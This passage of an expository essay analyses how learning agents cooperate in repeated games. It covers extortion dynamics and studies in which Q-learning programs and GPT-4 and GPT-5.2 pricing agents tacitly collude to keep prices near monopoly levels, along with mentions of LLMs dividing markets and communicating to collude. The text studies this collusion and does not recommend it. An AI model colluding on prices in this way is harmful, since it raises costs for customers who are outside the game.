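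Weis and colleagues ran three further experiments to explain how the cooperation arose. An agent that trained only with the random programs learned to identify its partner's strategy and adapt to it within a single game. A new agent that trained against a frozen copy of this agent learned to exploit that flexibility through extortion, responding in ways that made cooperation the copy's best choice while keeping the larger share of the points. When two extortionists then trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and their strategies became more cooperative. With one of the two algorithms, some of these pairs eventually fell back into mutual defection.

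This also explains why cooperation disappeared when agents were told their partner's type in advance. An agent that already knows its partner's type has no need to adapt during the game, so its partner cannot influence it. Recognising a partner normally helps cooperation because it lets players respond to past behaviour, but here the label replaced the learning that made reciprocity possible.

Every game lasted 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues used to approximate an endless game. The networks received the whole history and could in theory have learned to count to 100, but the researchers considered them too small for the fixed end to matter. One of the algorithms chose its moves by simulating only the next 15 rounds, so for most of the game its simulations didn't reach the end. Larger models might learn to identify the last round, and this experiment doesn't test whether they would still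 cooperate if they did.

### When cooperation means high prices

Cooperation between players can harm people outside the game. If two shops keep their prices high, each earns more than in a price war, but their customers pay more. Either shop could gain for a while by undercutting the other, so high prices last only if the other's expected response makes undercutting unprofitable overall. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have no explicit agreement.

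Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. A price cut led to a limited period of punishment, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. The result held when sellers differed in costs or demand, when the number of sellers changed, and when the market was uncertain.

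These programs learned independently, so independent learning doesn't always end in defection. Training length seems to matter, because the programs developed these punishments only after long training. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models, reports in its review of earlier work that the stability of such high prices depends on the timing of moves and on what sellers can observe.

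High prices can also arise without collusion, because a program may have stopped experimenting before it discovered that a lower price would earn more. Researchers can tell the difference by cutting one seller's price and watching how the other responds. If the other seller retaliates enough to make the cut unprofitable, the threat of punishment can sustain the high price. If it hardly reacts, the first seller had failed to learn that it could earn more by charging less. The punishments that Calvano and colleagues found are evidence of collusion, but failure to learn may contribute to high prices in other cases. John Asker and colleagues found that Q-learning programs can reach very different prices if they are given the information from the start that customers buy less when prices rise.

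### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into almost the same market. Each product costs 1 to make. Two sellers who consider only the current period would each charge 1.47 and earn 22.29. If both charged 1.92, the price a monopolist selling both products would choose, each would earn 33.75.

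The demand formula implies that a seller whose rival charges the monopoly price could earn about 41.2 by charging about 1.66. In prisoner's dilemma terms, T is 41.2, R is 33.75 and P is 22.29, so grim trigger's threshold is about 0.39. Collusion would therefore become impossible only if sellers were quite impatient or expected the market to close soon.

Each game lasted 300 periods, but the prompt didn't give a number of periods, so the horizon was hidden. The instruction to maximise profit "in the long run" strongly hinted that the future mattered. The models saw up to 100 periods of prices and their own sales, and could leave themselves notes for the next period. They couldn't communicate, and the prompt didn't suggest colluding or identify the rival as a computer.

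Fish and colleagues ran most of the experiments on GPT-4 with two versions of the prompt. One repeated that profit was the goal and warned against actions that would undermine it. The other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit-focused one led to much higher prices and total profits close to a monopolist's. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods for the other main conditions. The last column gives the profit gain, which is 0 per cent at the competitive profit and 100 per cent at the monopoly profit.

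| | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.62 | 55% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt, earlier profit preferred | 1.69 | 28.25 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, profit-focused prompt | 1.79 | 27.19 | 43% |

The second row reports a test of the shadow of the future. The researchers told the models that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, and prices hardly changed. But the instruction gave no discount rate. A seller with a δ of 0.9, who values the next period at 90 per cent of this one, also prefers earlier profit, and 0.9 is far above the threshold of 0.39. The result shows that vague advice to discount the future doesn't stop collusion, but the models might still respond to a δ of 0.2. The advice also made the models more likely to mention price wars in their plans, perhaps because it drew their attention to the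 future.

GPT-5.2 came out two years after the original experiment, and its results show that the tendency has survived large improvements in ability.

### Punishment, fear of punishment or failure to learn

Some of the evidence points to retaliation. With the profit-focused prompt, when one GPT-4 seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other typically cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about 0.2 cents. Both responses faded gradually over several periods. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments.

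The punishments look too small to sustain high prices by themselves. If the stronger response applied to larger cuts too, a seller could drop its price permanently from 1.92 to 1.66 and its rival would eventually cut by only about 5 cents. The first seller would then earn about 39 a period, compared with 33.75 from keeping the monopoly price. Rivals may react more strongly to large cuts than to the ordinary price changes in the data, but another experiment also suggests that punishment is weak. When the researchers gave the two sellers different prompts, the one with the profit-focused prompt lowered its price somewhat but still charged more than its rival and earned less.

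Plans to avoid price wars may do more to keep prices high than actual retaliation does. The models' plans contained 239 sentences about price wars, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the games, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and asked it for a new price. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, or about 5 per cent of the monopolist's markup. Inserting a plan to undercut the rival lowered them by about the same amount. The researchers also erased the models' other notes, so the inserted sentence was not the only change. But the two kinds of plan had opposite effects, which is good evidence that the written plans influence prices. A similar test could help show whether the rationales in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments influenced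 the models' moves.

Failure to learn is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in every run when it was the only seller. It also answered yes all 20 times under each prompt when asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Still, sellers with the profit-focused prompt sometimes charged more than a monopolist would, which lowers their joint profit and so serves no collusive purpose. The warning against harming profitability may have discouraged them from trying lower prices.

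Language models can also collude in other ways. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models competing in markets for several goods divided the markets between them without communicating directly, each specialising in different goods. Fish and colleagues found that models bidding in repeated auctions could keep their bids well below what the item was worth to them, depending on the prompt. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which models that could communicate did so to collude.

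Announcing the last period would help distinguish between these explanations, but Fish and colleagues used only one game length and never told the sellers what it was. If high prices depend on fear of retaliation, sellers who know that period 300 is the last should undercut each other then, and perhaps earlier. If prices stay high because the sellers have stopped experimenting, the announcement should make little difference.
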